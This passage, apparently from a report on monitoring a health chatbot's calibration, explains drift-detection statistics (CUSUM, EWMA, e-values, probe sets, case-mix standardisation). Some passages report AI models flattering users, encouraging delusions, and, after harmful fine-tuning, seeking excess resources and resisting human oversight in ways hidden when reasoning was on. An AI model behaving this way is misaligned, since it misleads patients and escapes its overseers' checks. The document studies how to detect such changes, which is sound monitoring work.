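Many dashboards use a moving window, which averages only the most recent results, such as the last 500 grades. The method is easy to understand, but the average doesn't fully reflect a change until 500 new grades have replaced the old ones. A shorter window reacts faster but is noisier. Extra rules can lengthen the delay. One of Şenol's monitors averaged 20 turns and discarded the first 20 averages, so it couldn't signal before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34.

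Repeated testing is a more serious problem. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines the common practice of monitoring an LLM judge by testing a moving window at the 5% level each time a new result arrives. On data with no change, this gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams. The 5% applies to a single test, and running hundreds of overlapping tests makes at least one false alarm much more likely. A moving window therefore needs a much stricter limit, which the auditor can find by simulation. Methods designed for monitoring without an end date offer firmer guarantees against false alarms.

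Some monitoring systems adjust the length of their window automatically. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes one for clinical models that updates a calibration curve as outcomes arrive and signals when the calibration error in its window grows too large. The system then identifies recent stable data that a hospital can use to recalibrate the model. This is a practical advantage over the CUSUM, which signals a problem but provides no new calibration curve.

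Steiner and colleagues noted that methods that keep updating their baseline for normal performance may miss small, gradual changes, because the baseline moves with the decline. If a chatbot's gap grew by half a point a month, each month would look much like the one before, but after a year the gap would be six points wider. A fixed baseline avoids this problem.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a compromise between a window and a CUSUM. It uses all past results but gives older ones steadily less weight. With d for stated confidence minus the result (1 or 0), the EWMA of the overconfidence gap is

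E_t = λd_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1}

If λ is 0.01, the newest answer has a weight of 1% and the answer 100 places before it has about 0.4%. The weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 199 answers. With a smaller λ, the chart can detect smaller gaps but takes longer to respond.

Neuburger and colleagues compared these charts at similar false-alarm rates, with one false alarm every 10,000 to 14,000 patients or so. Their p-chart included the extra rules for runs of points. The figures are the average numbers of patients before each chart signalled:

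| Change in event rate | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,000 | 990 | 750 |
| 1% to 3% | 600 | 350 | 320 |
| 10% to 15% | 400 | 400 | 330 |

The CUSUM was fastest each time, but *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) found a small advantage for the EWMA. It simulated a urology practice with 26 relevant patients per quarter, in which the share of unnecessary bone scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. The EWMA took 5.5 quarters on average to detect the rise, two kinds of CUSUM took 6.7 and 7.2, and the p-chart took 23. The two studies used different settings and set their false-alarm rates differently, so they don't show whether the EWMA or the CUSUM is faster in general. Both detect small, lasting changes well, but the p-chart is a poor choice when each period contains few cases.

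The EWMA is also easier to read. Its value estimates the current gap in percentage points, which a clinician can understand at once, while an S of 3.2 means little to anyone who didn't set up the chart. For surgery, Steiner and Woodall suggest showing staff the plot they find easy to read and running the CUSUM in the background to decide when to signal. The same arrangement would suit a chatbot.

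When the chart signals, the quickest response is to recalibrate the confidence scores and carry on, but Franck and colleagues advise against doing only that. The supplier may have changed the model, or the chatbot may have started to receive a kind of question it handles badly, and recalibrating would hide either problem without fixing it.

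## How can a system be tested continually without constant false alarms?

A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. That may be acceptable for a single test. But if an auditor tests a well-calibrated chatbot every week on fresh answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

and the auditor should expect two or three. Daily tests would give about 18 a year.

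Some auditors instead rerun the test on all the answers collected so far. Successive tests then share most of their data, which slows the buildup of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of a treatment that did nothing. When the analysts looked at the data 20 times, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 2.5% gave a false positive in 14.8% of the trials. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a similar result for rankings of six simulated language models that were equally good. With 200 looks, standard methods at the 5% level made an error in 30% to 51% of runs. The error rate was below 4% with a single planned look, so the extra errors came from the repeated looks alone.

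One option is a stricter significance level for each test. If each of 52 weekly tests has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the year is about 5%. But the auditor has to fix the number of tests in advance, and a second year needs a new allowance for false alarms. Control charts such as the CUSUM limit how often false alarms happen, though some will eventually occur. E-values can give a stronger guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen figure, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the auditor checks the results.

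### A fair bet against the chatbot

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It is usually explained as a bet. A sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the chatbot is calibrated. The odds are fair if the claim is true, so the sceptic should break even on average. If the sceptic makes a lot of money anyway, the claim is probably false.

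The sceptic puts all the money into each new bet, so the total after t bets is the product of the e-values:

M_t = e_1 × e_2 × … × e_t

Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often this total can become large if the claim is true:

P(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a 5% chance of a false alarm, α is 0.05 and the limit is 20. To see why, suppose the sceptic stops betting as soon as the total reaches 20, and this happens with probability q. The sceptic then ends up with at least 20q on average. No rule for when to stop can raise the average result of fair bets above the 1 unit the sceptic started with, so q can't exceed 1/20, or 5%.

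The auditor can therefore check the total after every answer, or grade extra answers because the total looks suspicious, and the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. But the auditor must choose the size of each bet before seeing the grade.

### A worked test for overconfidence

Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give a bet that works for any yes-or-no outcome. With c for stated confidence and y for the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

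e = 1 + λ(c − y)

where λ is the size of the bet. The following example is an illustration with λ = 1. A right answer then multiplies the total by c and a wrong one by 1 + c. If the chatbot is calibrated, the average multiplier is

c × c + (1 − c) × (1 + c) = 1

so the bet is fair at every level of confidence. If the chatbot is right more often than it states, the average is below 1, and the guarantee against false alarms still holds. The test therefore targets overconfidence and tolerates caution.

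At 90% confidence, a wrong answer multiplies the total by 1.9 and a right one by 0.9. If the true accuracy is 80%, the logarithm of the total grows per answer by an average of

0.8 × log 0.9 + 0.2 × log 1.9 = 0.044

The total therefore reaches 20 after about log 20 / 0.044 = 68 answers, although some runs will be much shorter or longer by chance.

A bet that suits a large gap can be too big for a small one. If the accuracy is 87%, each bet with λ = 1 has a positive expected return, but the losses compound and the total tends to shrink. More than half the time it never reaches 20. A smaller bet fixes this but is slower to detect the larger gap:

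| Bet | Answers needed if accuracy is 80% | Answers needed if accuracy is 87% |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 68 | Often never |
| λ = 1/3 | 118 | 650 |
| Half the starting money on each | 84 | 800 |

The last row is valid because an average of e-values is also an e-value. It is a sensible choice for an auditor who doesn't know how large the gap will be.

With enough answers, a test like this can also raise an alarm over a gap too small to matter. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) recommends one-sided tests with an explicit tolerance. An auditor who accepts a gap of up to two percentage points for the chatbot could replace c with c − 0.02. Detecting the fall to 80% accuracy would then take about 125 answers instead of 68.

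### Detecting a change that comes later

The simple product is slow to detect overconfidence that begins after a long calibrated period. While the chatbot is calibrated, the sceptic's total usually shrinks, by about 3% per answer in the example. If the chatbot stayed calibrated for 1,000 answers and its accuracy then fell to 80%, the total would take about 760 more answers to reach 20, because it would first have to climb back to its starting value. Surgeons' plots with no floor at zero have the same problem.

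PITMonitor, which Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, introduced in March 2026, avoids this by adding a little new money at every step. It works as follows:

1. For each prediction, the program computes the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the position of the actual outcome within the predicted distribution. If a patient's blood pressure turns out to be at the 30th percentile of the prediction, the PIT is 0.30. An overconfident model gives too many PITs near 0 and 1, because outcomes often fall outside the range it expected.
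2. The program ranks the new PIT among all those so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1, with a small random adjustment. If nothing has changed, the newest PIT is equally likely to have any rank, so this number is uniformly distributed even if the model is badly calibrated.
3. Before seeing the number, the program bets on where it will fall. It divides the range into bins (100 in Farran's experiments) and stakes more on bins where earlier numbers have landed. With 100 bins, the payoff e is 100 times the share staked on the correct bin, which averages 1 if the numbers are uniform.
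4. The program updates the total:

M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + w_t), where w_t = 1/(t(t + 1))

The amounts w_t are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The sceptic still has only 1 unit to bet, spread over all possible starting times. Ville's inequality therefore applies, and an alarm limit of 20 again keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 5%.

Farran tested PITMonitor on numerical predictions, but a chatbot's answer is either right or wrong. For outcomes like these, the standard definition of the PIT includes a random draw. When the chatbot states 90% confidence, a wrong answer gets a random number between 0 and 0.1, and a right one gets a random number between 0.1 and 1. If the chatbot is overconfident, more than 10% of these numbers would be expected to fall below 0.1.

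The experiments used 10,000 synthetic data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN, an older detector that adjusts the length of its own window, gave a false alarm in 0.9% and also detected the change in all the rest. These were the average delays:

| Type of change | PITMonitor, observations | ADWIN, observations |
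|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Starting in some inputs and spreading | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN was better on every measure in this test, so these results favour it for a few thousand graded answers. However, it has no guarantee for an unlimited stream, where Farran expects its false alarms to accumulate. Four of the other detectors gave false alarms in over 90% of the streams, but Farran ran them with default settings, so better-tuned versions might do well.

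The benchmark also didn't test changes in confidence alone, where PITMonitor should be most useful. Its synthetic changes made the model's predictions less accurate, which a method that tracks errors can detect. If an update made a chatbot state more confidence without changing its answers, the error rate would stay the same but the PITs would shift. An auditor could also detect this with ADWIN by giving it the difference between confidence and correctness instead of the errors alone.

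PITMonitor also estimates when the change happened, which could help an auditor match an alarm to a particular update. The estimate was off by an average of 1.2 observations for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. It was off by more than 1,800 when the change spread in stages, because the method tends to find the largest shift rather than the first.

A long quiet period makes detection harder. By then, the bets have adapted to thousands of old observations, and the new PITs gradually start to look normal as they join the ranking. Farran warns that the signal may fade before the total reaches the limit.

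### A chatbot that was overconfident from the start

PITMonitor tests for a change in calibration. If a chatbot states 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time from its first day, its PITs keep the same distribution, so PITMonitor has no change to detect. The absence of an alarm therefore isn't evidence that the chatbot is calibrated.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, developed a test of calibration itself. Their e-values measure whether the PITs are uniform, as they should be if the predictions are calibrated. The two methods should give different results for the same chatbot:

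| Chatbot's behaviour | PITMonitor | Test of Arnold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always calibrated | No alarm | No alarm |
| Always overconfident by ten points | No alarm | Alarm |
| Calibrated, then overconfident | Alarm | Alarm |
| Overconfident, then calibrated | Alarm | Alarm, probably before the improvement |

PITMonitor can raise an alarm for an improvement because it responds to change in any direction. The auditor then has to check the PITs to see whether calibration got better or worse.

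Arnold and colleagues illustrate the need for continual testing with a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If the forecaster notices a strong bias after six months, an ordinary p-value calculated at that point isn't valid, because the data determined when to stop. But if the forecaster waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year could cancel out the first, and the final test might detect neither. With e-values, the forecaster can check every day and stop at any time.

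A developer would do best to use both methods. The calibration test can establish whether the chatbot is overconfident at launch, and PITMonitor can then check for changes without repeating an alarm about a known gap.

### Separating the overall level from the slope

An alarm may not show whether the overall level of confidence (the calibration intercept) or its relation to correctness (the slope) has changed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates the two for models that predict whether borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, so the model predicts too few early repayments, even if it still identifies the borrowers most likely to repay early.

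Xu's slope test takes the number of repayments in each month as given and uses only the information about which loans they were. Suppose that m loans were repaid and that T is the sum of their predicted log-odds. In a logistic model with slope β, the probability of that particular set of loans, given m, is

exp(βT) / Z(β)

where Z(β) adds up the same expression for every possible set of m loans. The intercept cancels out because it contributes equally to every set of that size.

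The same idea could work for a chatbot. Suppose 60 of 500 graded answers are wrong, more than the stated confidence implies. If most of the 60 had relatively low confidence scores, the slope may be fine, and lowering all the scores could fix the problem. If the 60 had scores as high as the rest, the scores don't help in deciding which answers to check.

Xu tested the method on two models, using loans from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company, from January 2016 to August 2025. One model was replaced every January and the other was frozen in 2015. The monitor for the overall level signalled for both models in January 2018. The main slope test, which looks for a slope below a fixed minimum, never signalled. But a separate monitor for any change in slope signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the yearly model in August 2019. The slopes therefore seem to have changed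 while staying above the minimum. PITMonitor differs from a test of calibration in the same way.

Separating the slope from the level makes detection slower. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, one of Xu's slope monitors took a median of 45 months to detect a large fall in the slope, compared with 16 months for a CUSUM of the scores. But when only the overall level changed, the CUSUM still signalled in 81% of simulations, and the slope monitor signalled in none. A hospital probably couldn't wait 45 months for a warning about a chatbot, so the slope test is more useful for diagnosing a problem after a faster test has raised an alarm.

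### Complications with language models

A deployed language model can change in many more ways than a loan model, which changes when someone retrains it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, a discussion paper from June 2026, lists changes in users and their prompts, the documents the system retrieves, its tools, the model itself and its policy on refusing questions. Any of these could affect calibration, and a hospital may not hear about changes a supplier makes. The paper contains no experiments, but it sensibly advises treating an alarm as a sign that the old evidence of calibration may no longer apply and that the operator may have to establish calibration again for the changed system. In the meantime, the operator could send answers to human reviewers or turn off the affected feature.

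E-values can work with some dependence between answers. The bets stay fair as long as each answer's probability of being right, given everything the auditor has seen so far, is at least as high as the chatbot states.

Repeated questions violate that condition. Once an auditor has marked an answer wrong, its copies will be wrong too, whatever confidence the chatbot states. The auditor should therefore grade each distinct question only once, as with a CUSUM.

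Late outcomes cause a different problem. If a model predicts three-month survival every day, it makes about 90 predictions before the first outcome arrives, and a single event such as a flu epidemic may affect many of them. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simply multiplying the e-values then no longer gives the guarantee. One remedy is to multiply each e-value by a correction factor, but the factor can be very small if a future bet could lose nearly everything. Expert grades that arrive within a few days largely avoid this problem, which is another reason to prefer them to patient outcomes when testing a chatbot.

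### The price of the guarantee

The main drawback of protection against false alarms is slower detection. Sokolova and Sokolov measured this in simulated trials with up to 200 patients per group and a treatment that raised the response rate from 30% to 45%. With 20 planned looks at the data, e-values detected the benefit in 72.3% of trials, compared with 86.1% for a conventional design that sets its limits in advance. With a look after every pair of patients, e-values detected it in 75% and the conventional design in only 10%. The conventional design did so badly partly because the type of limit Sokolova and Sokolov chose became almost impossible to reach at the earliest looks, and other limits might have done better.

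Henzi and colleagues found a similar drawback when testing calibration on a fixed set of predictions. Their e-value test wrongly rejected a calibrated model in at most 1% of simulations, although the nominal rate was 5%. It also detected miscalibration less often than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard test that compares predictions with outcomes in bins. Most of the difference arose because the e-value test had to learn a good bet from part of the data. But the Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and on one set of predictions about credit card defaults it ranged from 0 to 0.91.

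Valentin's experiment with a simulated robot gives an idea of how many real problems such a monitor can miss. The robot drifted slightly as it moved, but the program estimating its position didn't account for the drift, so its estimates were overconfident. Valentin ran the monitor 20 times at each of three levels of drift, for 500 steps each. It raised an alarm in none of the runs at the lowest level, 3 at the middle level and 9 at the highest, so even at the highest level it missed the problem in 11 of 20 runs. The median alarm came at about step 330 at the middle level and step 143 at the highest. The absence of alarms at the lowest level is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because 20 runs are few and the program had a small fault even then.

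For a chatbot, the number of answers needed to detect a fall in accuracy depends mostly on whether the auditor needs a permanent guarantee against false alarms. A CUSUM with one false alarm every 100,000 answers takes about 220 answers to detect a fall from 90% to 82%. An auditor could instead use e-values designed for that fall, with PITMonitor's schedule for adding money. If the fall comes at the 10,000th answer, the money added then is only about one hundred-millionth of a unit, so it has to grow two-billion-fold to reach 20, which could take up to about 700 answers.

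Xu also describes a compromise, which adds a full unit of money at every step:

D_t = E_t × (D_{t−1} + 1)

Here E_t is the newest e-value and D_t is the total. This gives up the 5% lifetime guarantee, but the average number of answers before a false alarm is at least as large as the limit. With a limit of 100,000, that average would be at least 100,000 answers, and detecting the same fall would take at most about 375. For routine monitoring over several years, this or a CUSUM is the better choice, because an occasional false alarm does less harm than hundreds of answers of extra delay. The lifetime guarantee matters more when a single alarm has serious consequences, such as withdrawing a product.

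No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on a live health chatbot. The closest evidence comes from *E-valuator* (2025), which describes an e-value test that monitors an AI agent as it works and raises an alarm if the agent is likely to fail. On MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, the test kept the false alarm rate below the chosen limit at every setting. But it evaluates one task at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a system is overconfident across thousands of answers.

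## Has the model changed, or have the questions?

An alarm means that the overconfidence gap has probably widened. The cause may be a change in the model or in the case mix, which is the make-up of the questions a chatbot receives.

Suppose a chatbot's gap is 4 points in dermatology and 14 points in preventive medicine, close to the calibration errors that Boie and colleagues measured in those fields. If 80% of the questions are about dermatology, the pooled gap is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 6 points. If the questions are later split evenly between the two fields, the pooled gap rises to 9 points even though the model hasn't changed.

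A change in the mix can also hide a real decline. Suppose an update adds three points to the gap in both specialties.

| Version | Dermatology | Preventive medicine | Pooled, 80/20 traffic | Pooled, even traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 4 | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| After the update | 7 | 17 | 9 | 12 |

If traffic moves from an even split to 80/20 in the same month as the update, the pooled gap stays at 9 points, so an auditor who charts only that number will see no change.

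### Reweighting to a fixed mix

The remedy is to measure the gap in each specialty and average the results with weights that never change:

standardised gap = Σ_h W_h × gap_h

Here W_h is the share of questions from specialty h in a chosen reference period. Epidemiologists standardise in the same way when they compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations. With 80/20 weights, the standardised gap is 6 points before the update and 9 after it, however the mix of questions changes. The auditor should still report the raw gap, because it describes the answers users are getting now.

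Reweighting can be imprecise if a specialty has become rare. If two specialties are weighted equally but traffic has shifted to 95/5, the smaller one would supply only 25 of 500 graded answers but count for half of the result. At 80% accuracy and fixed confidence, the margin of error would be about 8 points instead of 3.5. Grading a set number of answers from each specialty avoids this loss of precision.

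The mix of health questions varies a great deal by time of day and by device. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026 and found that questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. According to Microsoft's *Health Check*, people on phones ask about symptoms and managing conditions at twice the rate of people on desktop computers. A company that launches a phone app could change the mix of questions it receives within weeks.

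Those differences matter because the answers to some kinds of question are much worse. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the safety of 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It rated 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms and conditions as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general information. If a tenth of all conversations shifted from general information to symptoms and conditions, the overall high-risk rate would rise by two to four percentage points with no change in the model.

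Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also report that the high-risk rate rose with each successive model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. People may have asked the newer models more personal questions, so a fair comparison of the models must hold the mix of questions constant.

### When the gap within a specialty moves too

Reweighting by specialty assumes that the gap within each specialty doesn't depend on who is asking. For diagnosis this is often false. A sign might appear in 80% of patients with a heart attack and 10% of patients without one. In an emergency department where half the patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, 89% of those with the sign would be having one. In a general practice where only one in ten is, it would be 47%. A model that states 89% is calibrated in the first setting and overconfident by 42 points in the second, and both sets of questions would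 count as "chest pain".

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when to expect this. A diagnostic model usually infers a cause, the disease, from its effects, the symptoms. If the disease becomes more or less common but its symptoms stay the same, discrimination is stable and calibration changes. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. If the patients change but the risk at a given age and cholesterol level doesn't, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated and its discrimination changes. If its calibration error differs between kinds of patient, the average error moves with the mix, as in the example of the two specialties.

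van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 published validations of heart disease models. Discrimination varied more for the prognostic models, as predicted, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak. The theory is still a good reason to group symptom questions by setting as well as by specialty, for example by separating a hospital's users from the general public.

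### Asking the same questions again

An auditor can hold the questions constant more directly with a probe set, a fixed list of questions that the chatbot answers on a schedule. If the wording and the grading stay the same, a change in the gap that is too large to be noise must come from the system. Probe sets also save work because experts can write the reference answers once and revise them only when medical guidance changes.

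Repeating the questions also makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question is hard both times. With n questions, a standard deviation σ per answer and a correlation r between the errors on the same question in the two rounds,

variance of the change = 2σ²(1 − r)/n

At 80% accuracy and fixed confidence, two separate random samples of 500 questions would give a margin of about 5 points. Asking the same 500 questions twice would reduce it to 2.7 points if r is 0.7, the value for copies of one small model in an earlier example.

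*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple statistic for discrete outcomes such as answering, refusing or referring the user to a human. It is the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x))

where g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x. A high D isn't necessarily bad, since an update may fix mistakes, but it identifies the requests that someone should read. D can't detect a change in the content of an answer. If a new version answers the same questions as before but with more certainty, D is zero, so an auditor of overconfidence has to score the confidence and correctness of each answer as well.

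A fixed list of probes doesn't test new kinds of question. If a weight-loss drug reaches the market after the experts have written the probes, the chatbot could be badly overconfident about it and still get perfect probe results. *RADE* therefore recommends also testing each update on fresh questions. The auditor can add some of these to the probe set but must measure a separate baseline for them, because otherwise the probe set's own case mix would change.

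### Updates under an unchanged name

Probe sets are particularly useful because suppliers often change a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two rounds of tests run under the model name gpt-5-chat-latest, in August and October 2025. Both rounds used the same 14 opening prompts, mostly about conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In October the balance had reversed. An older model, GPT-4o, behaved about the same in both rounds, so a difference in the test procedure is a less likely explanation for the change.

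In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for silent changes on a much larger scale. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten suppliers and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only very large jumps. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services.

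Nobody confirmed the 37 changes. Two suppliers refused to give details, although one said that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services on one large marketplace provide the probabilities it needs. (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the same problem for users who can see only the answers.) But the method costs about 14 cents per service per year, so a hospital could use it to decide when to run the full probe set ahead of schedule.

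A probe set can detect a change in a model only if it measures the behaviour that changed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

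The probes must also be routed the same way as users' questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests to the wrong servers. The fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, and the company's regular evaluations did not detect it. At 0.8%, a run of 500 probes would have included about four affected answers.

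Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 to products built around the company's models. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another made the system lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and the third told the models to be brief. Customers with direct access to the models were unaffected, so probes sent that way would have found nothing. Single-question probes would also have missed the fault in idle sessions. These were coding products, but a health chatbot has similar layers of software around its model.

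With both a probe set and graded live answers, an auditor can narrow down the cause of an alarm:

| Probe gap | Standardised live gap | Raw live gap | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | Wider | Wider | The model or its settings |
| Steady | Steady | Wider | More questions from weak specialties |
| Steady | Wider | Wider | New questions within specialties, or a fault that the probes bypass |

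If an LLM judge grades the answers, the auditor should first check that the judge hasn't changed.

### How small a change can a probe set detect?

A steady probe result is reassuring only if the test could have detected a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to check this. The study measured dispositions such as self-interest, the tendency of a model to seek more resources or access than its task needs. Kaplan tested each of two dispositions with 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and used a language model to classify the answers. A third test used 35 harmful requests.

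Kaplan first ran a null test, in which every version of a model answered all the questions twice. Any difference between the two rounds had to be noise. On self-interest, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, as expected by chance. Regrading the same answers showed that the classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

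The smallest change that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of passing it). On self-interest, this was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer and between 6.5 and 11 points for models whose answers varied more.

When a comparison found no change, Kaplan reported the smallest range around zero that contained the whole 90% interval. Kaplan could then replace "no change detected" with a more useful statement, such as "any change is probably smaller than 3 points".

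To test the method on known changes, Kaplan further trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct advice. A negative shift means more self-interested answers.

| Harmful share of training | Self-interest shift, reasoning on | Self-interest shift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
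|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

The true rates of harmful advice were probably higher, because the classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

The version trained on 75% harmful answers looked almost the same as the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but it gave harmful answers to 42% of medical questions when reasoning was off. A supplier that reduces reasoning to save time or money could therefore expose a fault that earlier probes missed. An auditor should run the probes at the reasoning setting that patients get and repeat them when that setting changes.

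A single overall score would not have revealed the damage, even at 100% harmful training. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4), although the score for self-interest worsened by about 18 points and the score for acceptance of human oversight by about 16. Two falls of that size lower the average by only about five points if the other five dispositions are unchanged, which is roughly the run's margin of error. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two dispositions, which guards against picking out a chance result. The self-interest score fell by 12 points on the new questions.

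The study didn't measure an overconfidence gap, and the changes it examined came from deliberate training rather than a supplier's update. The same steps would work for calibration if the auditor measured confidence minus correctness instead of the share of desired answers. Server differences are a practical obstacle, because readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers and a hospital usually can't choose which server answers.

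### Groups of patients can drift apart

A pooled figure can also hide a decline that affects only some patients. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied this using 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on cases from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also kept a second copy of each model, which a program recalibrated whenever calibration worsened across the whole population.

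For pneumonia, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them. The difference in accuracy between men and women grew for all three original models. Recalibration returned it to near its starting size for readmission, reduced its growth for mortality, and had no effect on it for pneumonia.

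The difference in calibration between two groups can shrink because calibration got worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed the same for women, so the difference between them shrank. Recalibration then helped men more, which widened the difference again. Men made up 91% of the cases, so they dominated the data that triggered and guided each recalibration. An auditor should therefore chart each group's own calibration as well as the difference between groups.

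Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a 1% threshold instead of 5%. They could compare only Black and White patients by race because the other groups were too small. For example, Native American and Alaska Native patients had about 290 operations a quarter, which would mean about seven cases of pneumonia at the average rate.

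### The cost of looking at twenty groups

Checking each specialty separately creates many more chances for a false alarm. An auditor who tests 20 specialties every month at the 5% level should expect 20 × 12 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms a year, even if the chatbot is perfectly calibrated.

Each specialty also needs its own sample. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a gap g at accuracy p, the number of graded answers is

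n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p(1 − p)/g²

This assumes stated confidence is about the same in every answer. At 85% accuracy, detecting a five-point gap takes about 315 answers per specialty, or 6,300 for 20 specialties. If the auditor could check only 50 answers per specialty, the chance of detecting that gap in a given specialty would be about 26%.

As with repeated weekly tests, a stricter significance level for each test (here 5%/20 = 0.25%) limits the chance of any false alarm in a month to 5%, but it raises the required sample to about 680 answers per specialty. False discovery control, which is less strict, limits the average share of alarms that are false. This suits an auditor who will check each alarm by grading more answers.

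The usual method, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, starts by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests and an acceptable false share q, the auditor finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m and flags every specialty up to that rank. Suppose that q is 10%, m is 20, and these are the five smallest p-values, with all the others above 0.10:

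| Rank | p-value | Limit, kq/m | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |

Separate tests at the 5% level would have flagged all five, while the 0.25% limit would have flagged only the first. If the tests are independent and no specialty has a real gap, the method gives a false alarm in about one month in ten. It treats each month separately, so an auditor who wants a guarantee for unlimited monitoring needs e-values or something similar.

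### Borrowing strength for small groups

Specialties with few graded answers produce the most extreme results by chance. With 30 graded answers at 85% accuracy, the standard error of the gap is 6.5 points. If 20 specialties of that size all had the same true gap, the largest measured gap would typically be about 12 points above it. Ranking specialties by raw gap would therefore mostly pick out those whose gaps were inflated by chance.

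Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each specialty's estimate towards the overall gap, and moving it further when there are fewer answers:

estimate_h = w_h × gap_h + (1 − w_h) × overall gap

w_h = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n_h)

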